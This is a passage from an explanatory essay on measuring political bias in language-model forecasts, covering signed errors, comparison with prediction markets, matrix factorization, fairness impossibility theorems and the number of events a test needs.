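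The evaluator should also keep the model from seeing market prices. A model that copies the price will agree with the market, even if its own estimate would have been different. The system's developers therefore left prices out of the prompt and blocked the main prediction market websites. They also asked each question several times, because the answers varied. On one set of questions, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114.

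To compare the model with a market, the evaluator should record the market price at the same moment as the forecast. A price from the next day may reflect a poll published after the forecast.

The test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. IARPA's contest scored an unanswered yes-or-no question as a forecast of 50%. This is reasonable in a contest about accuracy, but in a test of bias it can show a lean the model doesn't have. If the left has a 20% chance in a race and the model declines to answer, filling in 50% adds a 30-point error in the left's favour. It's better to leave refusals out of the average and report how many there were on each kind of question.

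The evaluator then waits for the results without changing the questions, the coding or the forecasts. Waiting makes the test slow, but it rules out leakage of the results, a serious problem in tests that use past events.

### The signed error

For each question, let *q* be the probability the model gave to the outcome that helps the left. Let *z* be 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The signed error is *q* − *z*, and its average over all questions is the model's measured directional bias. A positive average means the model overestimated how often outcomes that help the left would happen.

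Here is an example with four races, in which *m* is the probability implied by a market price:

| Race | Model (*q*) | Market (*m*) | Left won? (*z*) | Model's error (*q* − *z*) | Market's error (*m* − *z*) | Gap (*q* − *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
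| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.05 | +0.075 |

The model's mean error is +0.125, or 12.5 percentage points in favour of the left. Its four probabilities add up to 2.5, so its forecasts imply that the left would win 2.5 of the four races on average. The left won two. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the four races also gives 0.125.

Luck could easily explain an error of this size. If the left had won race B, the model's mean error would have been −0.125, and the same forecasts would have seemed to favour the right. A real test needs many more questions and a standard error for the mean error. The evaluator can't test for bias using only the races the left won, because any forecast below 100% is too low in those races, even if the forecaster is unbiased.

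### Comparing the model with a market

In the example, the model's mean error is 0.075 higher than the market's, which is exactly the average gap between their forecasts. This is true for any set of questions, because the result cancels out:

(*q* − *z*) − (*m* − *z*) = *q* − *m*

If the left had lost all four races, the mean errors would have been +0.625 for the model and +0.55 for the market. If it had won all four, they would have been −0.375 and −0.45. The model's mean error is 0.075 higher than the market's whichever races the left wins.

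The model's errors in the example range from −0.30 to +0.60, mostly because each race has to end in a 0 or a 1, while the gaps range only from +0.05 to +0.10. An evaluator therefore needs far fewer questions to measure the average gap than the average error. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait for the results. The developers of the AIA system, for example, compared its forecasts with the prices of 1,750 questions that were still open.

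However, a calculation without the actual results cannot show which forecast is wrong. When a model rates the left 7.5 points higher than a market does, the model may be overrating the left, the market may be underrating it, or both may be true.

The size and direction of the gap can also depend on which market the evaluator uses. In the last month before the 2024 presidential election, Trump's chances averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, about 57% on Kalshi and 53% on PredictIt, according to Crane and Strumpf. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. A language model that gave Trump 55% throughout the month would have seemed to favour Democrats by 4.5 points compared with Polymarket, and Republicans by 2 points compared with PredictIt. A study of more than 2,500 political markets in that campaign by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction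 markets*, also found that prices for identical contracts diverged between exchanges.

Some evidence suggests that market prices don't have a consistent political lean. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Zitzewitz of election betting from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced. Even if prices are unbiased on average, they could still be too favourable to one side in a particular year. They can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to politics. Casual bettors tend to overpay for long shots, so if most of the left's candidates in a set of races are long shots, prices may overstate the left's chances.

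### Separating information from bias

A model may disagree with a market because it knows something the market has missed. To find out, the evaluator has to bring the results back in and check whether the model's disagreements predicted the market's mistakes. They can do this by fitting a straight line to the data:

*z* − *m* = *a* + *b*(*q* − *m*)

The left-hand side of the equation is how much better the left did than the price implied. The slope, *b*, measures how much the market's error increased with the model's disagreement. Suppose the model rates the left 10 points above the market in one group of races and 2 points above it in another. If *b* is 1, the left beats its price by 8 points more in the first group, so the difference between the model's disagreements was fully justified. If *b* is 0, that difference contained no useful information. The intercept, *a*, is how much the left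 beat its price on average when the model and the market agreed.

The evaluator can use these numbers to work out each side's mean error. If *G* is the average gap, the model's mean error is (1 − *b*)*G* − *a* and the market's is −*bG* − *a*. With an average gap of 0.075, three possible results would be:

| Slope (*b*) | Intercept (*a*) | Model's mean error | Market's mean error | Interpretation |
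|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.075 | 0 | The market was right on average, and the model overrated the left |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.075 | The model was right on average, and the market underrated the left |
| 1 | −0.075 | +0.075 | 0 | The model knew in which races the left would do better than its price, but added 7.5 points to its chances everywhere |

A model can therefore be well informed and biased at the same time. An evaluator who looked only at the slope would miss this.

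In the four-race example, the slope is exactly 0 and the intercept is −0.05. The formulas reproduce the mean errors of +0.125 for the model and +0.05 for the market. There is no sign that the model's forecasts contained information missing from the market's, but four races are far too few to rule it out.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a similar calculation on real data, predicting results from a weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast, with weights that add up to 1. This is the same as fitting the line above with the intercept fixed at zero. On heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.111. But its forecasts got a weight of 0.33, and the combination scored 0.106, better than either alone. On market questions from ForecastBench, the system's weight was 0.87.

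An auditor who treated every departure from the market price as bias would therefore have been wrong about this system. The developers weren't studying politics, though, and a version of the test without side coding or an intercept can't detect a constant lean. Their estimates were also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.12 to 0.47 for the weight of 0.33 and 0.42 to 1 for the weight of 0.87. Using data on how events turned out brings back the chance variation that the simple comparison removed, so separating information from bias takes many more questions than measuring the gap from the market price.

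### Leonid's proposal

A user called Leonid suggested a different method on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The post, *Political Alignment of LLMs*, appears to date from 2025. It proposes looking for patterns in the errors of many forecasters, on the assumption that part of each error follows a simple equation:

error = *C* · *B*

*C* is the question's political charge, meaning how strongly it divides left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters. *B* is the forecaster's bias. In Leonid's examples, whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow has almost no charge, and whether inflation will rise under the Trump administration is highly charged. A biased forecaster will make a politically slanted error on the inflation question but not on the rain question. *C* and *B* can each be a list of numbers, to allow for several kinds of bias, but the idea is easiest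 to follow with one number each.

Leonid says the method comes from an IARPA contest with $250,000 in prizes, and that correcting for forecasters' biases was one of the techniques that helped most in winning it. The description fits Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2, which began in May 2019. Contestants received a stream of forecasts from hundreds of non-experts and tried to combine them more accurately than IARPA's own method did. After an earlier contest, IARPA had concluded that simpler techniques, such as giving more weight to accurate forecasters, had been "mined to exhaustion", so correcting for bias was a sensible thing to try.

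IARPA announced the winners in January 2020, after 304 questions had resolved. Under the contest's bonus rules, the first prize of $69,923.08 implies that the winner beat the benchmark by at least 20%. But the winners appear under usernames, none of which is Leonid, so the list doesn't confirm the story. The announcement also omits the winner's method, so it's not independent evidence that the bias correction works.

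### How matrix factorization finds the pattern

*C* and *B* are both unknown at the start. *Matrix factorization* estimates them from a table of errors, with one row for each forecaster and one column for each question. A computer looks for one number per row and one number per column so that multiplying each row's number by each column's number comes as close as possible to the errors in the table.

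In this simplified example, each cell shows how many percentage points a forecaster's error was above or below the group's average error on that question:

| Forecaster | Democrats win the Senate (*C* = 4) | Republican president's approval rises (*C* = −3) | Rain in Paris (*C* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*B* = 2) | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Ben (*B* = 1) | +4 | −3 | 0 |
| Carla (*B* = −1) | −4 | +3 | 0 |
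| Dan (*B* = −2) | −8 | +6 | 0 |

The computer starts with only the twelve errors. It can find the charges and biases by guessing the charges, calculating the biases that best fit the table, using those biases to improve the charges, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Here, seven numbers reproduce all twelve errors exactly. Real errors are much messier, so the fit is only approximate.

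The method can also fill in missing cells. If Dan hadn't answered the question about the president's approval, we could still estimate his error from the other answers as −2 × −3 = +6 points. Leonid proposes correcting forecasts on unresolved questions by using this method to estimate the part of the error that comes from bias, then subtracting it.

The example uses differences from the group's average because a surprising result affects everyone's errors. If all four forecasters give the Democrats about a 30% chance and the Democrats win, all four will have large negative errors. In a factorization of the raw errors, this shared surprise could look like a strong political charge.

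But subtracting the average also removes the event's result from the calculation, as in the comparison with a market. The numbers then measure how the forecasters differ from one another, not how accurate they are. If everyone in the group overrated the left by the same 10 points, the factorization would find no bias. The evaluator would still need the signed errors to detect this shared bias.

### Why the method needs known partisans

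The calculation can't show which end of the scale is left-wing. Changing the sign of every *C* and every *B* leaves all the products the same, so Dan's bias could just as well be +2 and Ana's −2. The scale may not even be political. Forecasters might differ more in whether they consistently expect change or stability than in whether they lean left or right.

The same problem comes up in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write notes about misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system uses matrix factorization to work out which raters usually disagree, and publishes a note only if raters on both sides find it helpful. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain that each predicted rating includes the product of the rater's position and the note's position, the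 same form as *C* · *B*. They warn that the positive and negative ends of this scale don't correspond to named political camps.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the analysis with 212.9 million ratings. They found that adding a second scale clearly improved predictions of ratings they had held back, while a third made almost no difference. They interpret the main scale as left versus right, because it strongly divides raters on topics such as immigration and elections, and because other researchers found that X's own version of it matches an independent measure of ideology. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions. Both interpretations needed information from outside the factorization.

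The main political division isn't always between left and right. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) applied a related method to political retweets on Twitter in nine countries. In eight of them, the main scale matched the left–right divide, but in Germany it separated supporters of the establishment from populists.

To check that a scale is political, an evaluator needs forecasters whose politics they know from another source. For example, Crane and Strumpf had party registration data for traders on PredictIt in 2016. Registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump to win, compared with 58% for registered Republicans. If a scale from a factorization separates the members of the two parties, it is at least partly political, and the evaluator can see which end corresponds to which party. Otherwise, the evaluator has no good reason to call what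 the scale measures political bias.

Known partisans don't show where zero should be, though. Suppose Democrats overrate the left by 2 points on average and Republicans underrate it by 10. A model halfway between them would still be biased, because it would underrate the left by 4 points. A score near zero can also mean there isn't enough data. Goyal and colleagues point out that Community Notes pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, so a new rater looks neutral until enough ratings accumulate. If an evaluator used this technique, a model with few forecasts would also look neutral.

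### Will partisans fight over the questions?

A commenter on Leonid's post predicted that people who benefit from a false belief would try to keep out questions that would expose it. To make one of the commenter's abstract examples concrete, suppose an activist opposes a policy because it lowers wages, but most opponents think it increases crime. The activist doubts that the policy affects crime but is glad when a model predicts that it will increase crime, because the prediction turns users against the policy. The activist will therefore object to any question about crime.

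Leonid replied that biases on different topics go together. For example, biases about the war in Ukraine are strongly correlated with biases about US domestic issues, so removing every question about Ukraine wouldn't hide a bias about the war. The commenter answered that partisans would then attack whole groups of related questions and form alliances with people who cared about the other topics.

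The Community Notes data partly support Leonid. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about Ukraine or COVID, then used those positions to predict ratings of Ukraine notes. The typical prediction error fell from 0.383 to 0.282, on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), so people's ratings on other topics help predict how they'll judge claims about Ukraine. The main scale accounted for only 0.031 of this improvement and the second scale for 0.070, so an evaluator who measured only one kind of bias could miss most of the pattern. The researchers couldn't establish that the second scale in this experiment measured trust in institutions.

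These were people rating how helpful notes were, and biases may not correlate in the same way in a language model's forecasts. A model could also have picked up a false belief about Ukraine that is unrelated to its errors on other topics. An evaluator who wants to measure bias on Ukraine should therefore include questions about Ukraine.

A fixed selection rule addresses the commenter's concern more directly, because neither side can remove individual questions. If the two sides can't agree on the rule, each could nominate half the questions, and the evaluator could publish the results for each half separately.

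### What if people dispute the official figures?

The commenter also pointed out that the US government's own figures would settle a question about inflation under Trump, and that the administration had already fired labour statisticians over numbers it didn't like. In the best-known case, described in Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025. She was commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes both the jobs numbers and the consumer price index. According to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, Trump claimed that she had "faked" the jobs numbers. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication.

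Leonid answered that each question's fine print should name the source. The commenter replied that this changes the question to whether the administration will *say* that inflation rose. Someone who expects Trump to cause inflation may also expect the administration to manipulate the figures, and the two beliefs push the forecast in opposite directions. Leonid thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel exactly. If they did, the question would have almost no political charge, and the evaluator would just need more questions.

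A forecast can be unbiased even when the beliefs behind it are wrong. Suppose the true chance of inflation above 3% is 60%, and the government will report it honestly. A model assigns a 75% chance to inflation above 3%, but also a 20% chance that the government would hide it. Its forecast for the official figure is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, so it shows no bias on this question. But the model would still mislead a user who asked about either inflation or the honesty of the statistics. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. The evaluator would need to ask about other things, such as a private measure of prices and later revisions to the official figures.

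Conversely, if a government did falsify its statistics, a model that correctly predicted the true figures would look biased. Election results are usually easier to check, because parties, courts and journalists examine them.

Even a precise rule can produce a wrong answer. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* was a bet on the war in Ukraine. Its rules counted an intersection in the city as captured if any part of it was shaded red on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map without authorization in November 2025 to show a false Russian advance, just as the bet was being settled. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the edit allowed the bet to pay out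 before the institute removed the change.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says that the map now carries a warning while staff are editing it. Evaluators can avoid scoring a short-lived edit by requiring the result to remain in the source for a week. They also don't have to accept an exchange's ruling in unclear cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a staff member decides these cases at Kalshi, while on Polymarket the owners of a cryptocurrency vote on them.

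### What about disagreements over values?

Finally, the commenter objected that many political disagreements are about values, not predictions. Leonid agreed that no forecast can settle whether income inequality is bad in itself, but argued that most arguments about inequality are about its effects on things like growth and crime. On this view, political bias will mostly appear in claims about consequences, which evaluators can check.

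*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found evidence of bias in models' answers about economic cause and effect. It used questions for which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect opposite answers. Closed-source models got 72.5% right when the correct answer fitted the pro-intervention view and 64.1% when it fitted the pro-market view. The gap was wider for open-source models. Two Claude models were exceptions and did slightly better when the pro-market answer was correct.

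But correcting these errors might not change the models' values. The commenter argued that people often start with a value and then look for facts to support it, so someone who has to give up one argument against inequality will find another. It's unclear whether language models do the same.

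## Why fairness measures conflict when one side wins more often

People who agree on the questions and trust the results can still disagree about which errors count as bias. When one side wins more often than the other, an unbiased forecaster will fail one intuitive check for bias unless its predictions are perfect. This check groups races by who won and compares the odds the model gave each side's winners before the election. If the left's winners got much better odds than the right's, the model appears to have underrated the right.

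### Grouping races by who won

Suppose a forecaster covers 100 two-candidate races. It gives the left an 80% chance of winning in 75 of them and a 20% chance in the other 25. It is calibrated, so the left wins 60 of the 75 and 5 of the 25.

| Chance given to the left | Races | Left wins | Right wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The forecaster gave the left an average chance of (60 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 65 = 75% in the races the left won, but gave the right an average chance of only (15 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8) / 35 = 54% in the races the right won.

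A supporter of the right might see this 21-point gap as proof of bias, and counting wrong calls makes the disparity look even worse. If we assume the forecaster calls each race for the side it rates more likely to win, it missed 15 of the right's 35 wins (43%) but only 5 of the left's 65 (8%).

Yet the forecasts are sound. They implied 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 65 wins for the left, and the left won 65, so the mean signed error is zero. The gap appears because the left was the favourite in most races, so most of its wins were expected, while many of the right's wins were upsets.

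We can explain the gap by measuring the surprise of each result as 100% minus the chance given to the winner. In the 75 races where the left was the favourite, its 60 wins were each a 20-point surprise, for a total of 1,200 points. The right's 15 wins were each an 80-point surprise, which is also 1,200 in total. In the other 25 races, each side's total is 400. Both sides therefore have 1,600 points of surprise overall, but the left has 65 wins and the right only 35, so the average is about 25 points per win for the left and 46 for the right.

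If a forecaster's mean signed error is zero, the two totals are equal, because the errors in races the left won cancel the errors in races it lost. The side with fewer wins therefore always has more surprise per win. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the same rule for calibrated forecasts.

The effect can be large when one outcome is rare. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) used prediction markets on the war in Ukraine, and only 3 of its 65 markets on capturing territory resolved "yes". A forecaster whose errors on those markets averaged zero would have an average error about 21 times as large for captures as for failures to capture. A forecaster who gave capture a 10% chance in every market would expect 6.5 captures, more than twice the real number, and so would overrate the attacker. But that forecaster would be off by 90 points on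 each capture and only 10 points on each failure, so grouping the errors by outcome would suggest that the forecaster had underrated the attacker.

### Why bad forecasters look good after an upset

Statisticians call a similar problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after an extreme event, someone who always predicts disaster will look wise. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Across all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 compared with 0.67). But among roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 compared with 2.12).

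*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) includes surprising election results among the events that can cause this problem. A pundit who predicts an upset in every race will be right about every upset, and viewers who remember only the upsets won't notice the pundit's many wrong predictions.

The solution is to group events by forecast and then compare the forecasts with the results, as in a calibration check. Evaluators can also safely group races by anything else the forecaster knew in advance, such as the state or which party held the seat. An unbiased forecaster's average error should be zero in each group, apart from luck.

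### The impossibility theorems

The best-known dispute of this kind was about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, equally reliable ratings have to produce unequal error rates.

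*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities. It considers three conditions that a fair score might be expected to meet. We can apply them to elections by treating the two parties' candidates as the groups and winning as the event.

| Condition | Meaning for candidates | In the example |
|---|---|---|
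| Calibration within groups | 80% of the left's candidates given an 80% chance win, and the same is true of the right's candidates and of every other probability | Met |
| Balance for the positive class | The left's winners and the right's winners had the same average chance | Not met (75% and 54%) |
| Balance for the negative class | The left's losers and the right's losers had the same average chance | Not met (46% and 25%) |

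Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a forecaster can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In two-candidate races, the two balance conditions are equivalent, because each loser's chance is 100% minus the winner's. On other questions, such as whether each party's bills will pass, a forecaster can meet one without the other.

The proof is short. Suppose that winners from both parties had the same average chance, *y*, and losers from both parties had the same average chance, *x*. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chances given to each party's candidates must add up to its number of wins. With 65 wins for the left and 35 for the right:

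- Left: 65*y* + 35*x* = 65
- Right: 35*y* + 65*x* = 35

Adding the equations gives *y* + *x* = 1, and subtracting them gives *y* − *x* = 1. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every winner must have had a 100% chance and every loser 0%. If each side had won 50 races, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, such as 70% for winners and 30% for losers.

This argument depends only on the totals, so it applies to any forecaster that gets each side's number of wins right, even one that isn't fully calibrated.

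Chouldechova's version applies to yes-or-no predictions. For one party's candidates, let *p* be the share who win, *V* the share of predicted winners who do win, *M* the share of actual winners the forecaster missed, and *F* the share of losers it wrongly predicted would win. These are always related by:

*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *M*)

In the example, *V* is 80% for both parties, so a prediction that a candidate will win is equally reliable for either party. But *p* is 65% for the left and 35% for the right, so *F* and *M* can't both be the same for the two parties. For the left, *M* is 8% and *F* is 43%. For the right, *M* is 43% and *F* is 8%.

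### How large the conflict is

The theorems don't say how unequal the surprise has to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that does. It links calibration errors and differences in average scores to the forecaster's Brier score and the difference between the groups. For a calibrated forecaster of two-candidate races, it simplifies to:

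gap in surprise = Brier score × (*L* − *R*) / (*L* × *R*)

Here, *L* and *R* are the shares of races won by the left and the right. The forecaster in the example has a Brier score of 0.16, so the gap is 0.16 × 0.30 / (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.21, or 21 points.

| Left's share of wins | Gap with a Brier score of 0.16 | Gap with a Brier score of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 52% | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
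| 65% | 21 points | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 60 points | 30 points |

The conflict therefore hardly matters when the parties split the races almost evenly, but it matters a lot when most of the races are in one party's safe seats. Elzayn and Goldin point out that better forecasts make the gap smaller even if nobody tries to make them fairer.

An evaluator can use the equation to calculate how large a gap to expect from an unbiased forecaster. If the left won 65% of the races, an unbiased forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 would have an average error about 21 points larger when the right won than when the left won. If a model with the same score had a gap of 35 points, the extra 14 could be bias or luck, and the evaluator would learn more from the signed errors than from the gap.

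### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Question it answers | When it misleads | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | Did the left win as often as the forecasts implied? | Errors in opposite directions cancel out | A government buyer who wants one figure for overall lean |
| Calibration by side | Did each side's outcomes happen as often as the model said, at every probability? | A vague forecaster can pass by giving everyone the base rate | Someone who makes decisions using individual forecasts |
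| Equal surprise | Did both sides' winners have the same average chance? | One side wins more often | A party that thinks low odds cost its winning candidates donations |
| Equal Brier score | Were the forecasts equally accurate on questions about each side? | One side's questions are harder to predict | A user who wants equally good information about both parties |

In a two-candidate race, the forecasts for the left's and right's candidates have the same squared error, so the two parties' Brier scores across the same races are always equal. Grouping the races by winner brings back the original problem. In the example, the Brier score is 0.09 for races the left won and 0.30 for races the right won.

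The evaluator therefore has to compare different questions, such as races in left-leaning and right-leaning states, which may not be equally difficult. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that even perfect forecasts get worse scores when events are less predictable. Raising an event's true chance from 10% to 20% worsens a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.07, seven times as much as overestimating a chance by 10 points. A difference between the two sides' scores can therefore easily reflect how close their races were. Comparing the model's score with a market's on the same questions removes most of this problem.

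The right measure also depends on how people use the forecasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-positive rates matter for decisions to detain people, because each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended. It says that calibration makes a medical score usable for a doctor who reads the score before choosing a cutoff. A published election forecast is more like the medical score, because readers use it for many different decisions and need 80% to mean the same thing for both parties.

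An evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results, because a critic who can choose afterwards will probably find one that the model fails. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy every fairness criterion on a finite list and still violate another, so no such list can certify that a model is fair. They also consider giving both groups the same scores overall. In politics, this would mean giving each party's candidates the same average chance of winning, which no calibrated forecaster can do when one party wins more often.

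### The case for equal error rates

Equal error rates are appealing because they give the same treatment to people who did the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if non-offenders in one group get higher risk scores than non-offenders in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to deserve them. A candidate could make a similar complaint. If donors follow forecasts, the right's eventual winners in our example will have raised less money than the left's.

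But nobody could have fixed this by looking at the forecasts, because the right's 15 upset winners had the same 20% chance as 60 of its candidates who lost. A forecaster who couldn't tell the winners from the losers would have had to raise the chances of all 75, which would have misled donors about the 60 who lost. Higher odds may not always help a candidate either, since supporters of a heavy favourite may decide they don't need to vote.

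The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a stronger objection in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Imagine that people are randomly assigned to two rooms, and each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A forecaster uses each label as the forecast. Room A has 12 coins labelled 75% and 8 labelled 12.5%, while room B has 10 labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the coins that land heads have an average forecast of 69% in room A and 52% in room B, because room A's coins are easier to predict.

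Reading the labels is obviously fair, so Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal surprise. The example rules out every one of the paper's eleven statistical criteria except calibration within groups. The same thing could happen with bills in Congress. If half of each party's bills pass but the outcomes of one party's bills are easier to predict, an unbiased forecaster will be less surprised when that party's bills pass.

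Other philosophers object that real social groups are not like randomly filled rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Political parties aren't necessarily disadvantaged groups, but calibration can hide uneven accuracy in election forecasts too. Suppose a model uses detailed evidence to forecast urban races but gives the right's candidate in every rural race a 60% chance, because the right wins 60% of them. The model is calibrated and has no average error, but its rural forecasts are nearly useless for telling which races the right will win. An evaluator who looked only at calibration and signed errors would miss this.

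Unequal surprise or unequal accuracy can therefore be a reason to investigate. Hedden accepts that violating one of the rejected criteria may be evidence of unfairness, even though it is not unfair in itself. The evaluator can check whether a market or another forecaster predicted the same rural races better. If one did, the model neglected available information. If every forecaster did badly, those races were probably hard to predict.

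### What happens when developers train for equal surprise

A developer who wants a model to be equally surprised by both sides' wins could make each side's wins count equally in training. In the example, each win for the right would count 65/35 = 1.86 times as much as a win for the left. Lerch and colleagues explain that weighting a score by the outcome changes which forecast gets the best expected score. For a race where the left's true chance is 80%, the best answer becomes:

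0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.86) = 68%

Where the true chance is 20%, the best answer becomes 12%. The model then passes the test, because it gave each side's winners an average chance of 64%. But its forecasts imply only 54 wins for the left instead of 65, so it underrates the left by an average of 11 points per race. Its Brier score rises only from 0.160 to 0.172, so someone checking overall accuracy might not notice.

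Other training methods can't avoid this conflict. If the model's average surprise is *s* for both sides' wins, its mean signed error is (35*s* − 65*s*) / 100 = −0.3*s*. This error is zero only if *s* is zero, which requires the model to give every actual outcome a probability of 100%.

A developer could also cause the problem accidentally by balancing the training data to include as many wins for the right as for the left. Medical researchers sometimes do something similar when a disease is rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that this balancing made models strongly overestimate the chance of the rarer outcome, without making them any better at distinguishing patients who would have it from those who wouldn't.

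### Partial fixes and other training targets

A model can stay calibrated if the developer equalizes only one kind of error, but this requires making some forecasts less informative. Pleiss and colleagues showed that the best available method is to withhold information about randomly chosen members of the group with the better forecasts. Suppose 60% of the left's bills and 50% of the right's bills pass, and the forecasts for bills that pass fall short of 100% by an average of 20 points for the left's and 30 for the right's. To raise the left's figure to 30, the developer would have to replace half of the forecasts for the left's bills, chosen at random, with a flat 60%. This would create a gap in the other kind of error. The average chance given to bills that failed would rise from 30% to 45% for the left's and stay at 30% for the right's.

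Calibration and equal error rates are easier to reconcile when forecasts are turned into yes-or-no calls. Reich and Vijaykumar show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibrated probabilities can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. In our 100 races, the forecaster could combine 20 of the races where the left has an 80% chance with the 25 where it has a 20% chance, and give the left 47% in all 45. It would stay calibrated, and its calls would miss about 32% of the left's wins and 31% of the right's. But it would lose information about those races, and its Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. The gap in average surprise would also grow, from 21 points to 26.

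Elzayn and Goldin found a similar trade-off in an experiment with the COMPAS data. They trained models with increasingly large penalties for giving the two groups' reoffenders different average scores. As the penalty grew, the difference shrank but calibration got worse. The total of the two kinds of unfairness increased because the models became less accurate.

Training on the other measures in the table can also backfire. A model could reach a mean signed error of zero by overrating the left in Senate races and underrating it in House races. It could become calibrated by giving the left a 65% chance, its base rate, in every race. The easiest way to equalize two Brier scores may be to make the better forecasts worse.

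Training on the ordinary Brier score avoids these incentives, because reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score. But a small lean barely affects the score, so a developer still needs to check the signed errors on questions the model didn't see in training.

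## How many events are needed, and why one election counts for little

Even an unbiased forecaster's signed errors rarely average exactly zero, because luck decides close races. An evaluator therefore needs enough events to distinguish a real lean from luck. Detecting a lean of 5 percentage points takes nearly 800 close events if their results are independent. Election results aren't independent, because a party that does better than expected in one race usually does so almost everywhere. An election with hundreds of races can therefore provide as little information as a handful of independent events.

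### The calculation for independent events

Suppose a forecaster gives the left a 50% chance in a race that really is a toss-up. The signed error is −0.5 if the left wins and +0.5 if it loses, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Chance errors partly cancel out over many races, and the standard error of the mean signed error over *n* independent races is 0.5/√*n*. With 100 races it is 5 percentage points, so an unbiased forecaster's mean error would fall between about −10 and +10 points 95% of the time.

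Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of calling an unbiased model biased, and want an 80% chance of detecting a bias that exists. This second figure is the test's *power*. To keep the first risk at 5%, they can declare a bias only if the mean error is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true bias is exactly that large, luck will leave the measured error short of the threshold half the time. The bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time, which makes 2.8 standard errors in total:

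bias = 2.8 × 0.5 / √*n*

Rearranging gives the number of events:

*n* = (2.8 × 0.5 / bias)²

| Bias to detect | Independent toss-ups needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 |
| 5 points | 784 |
| 3 points | 2,178 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many events. With sixteen Senate races, a test could reliably detect only a bias of 35 percentage points or more, even if every race were an independent toss-up.

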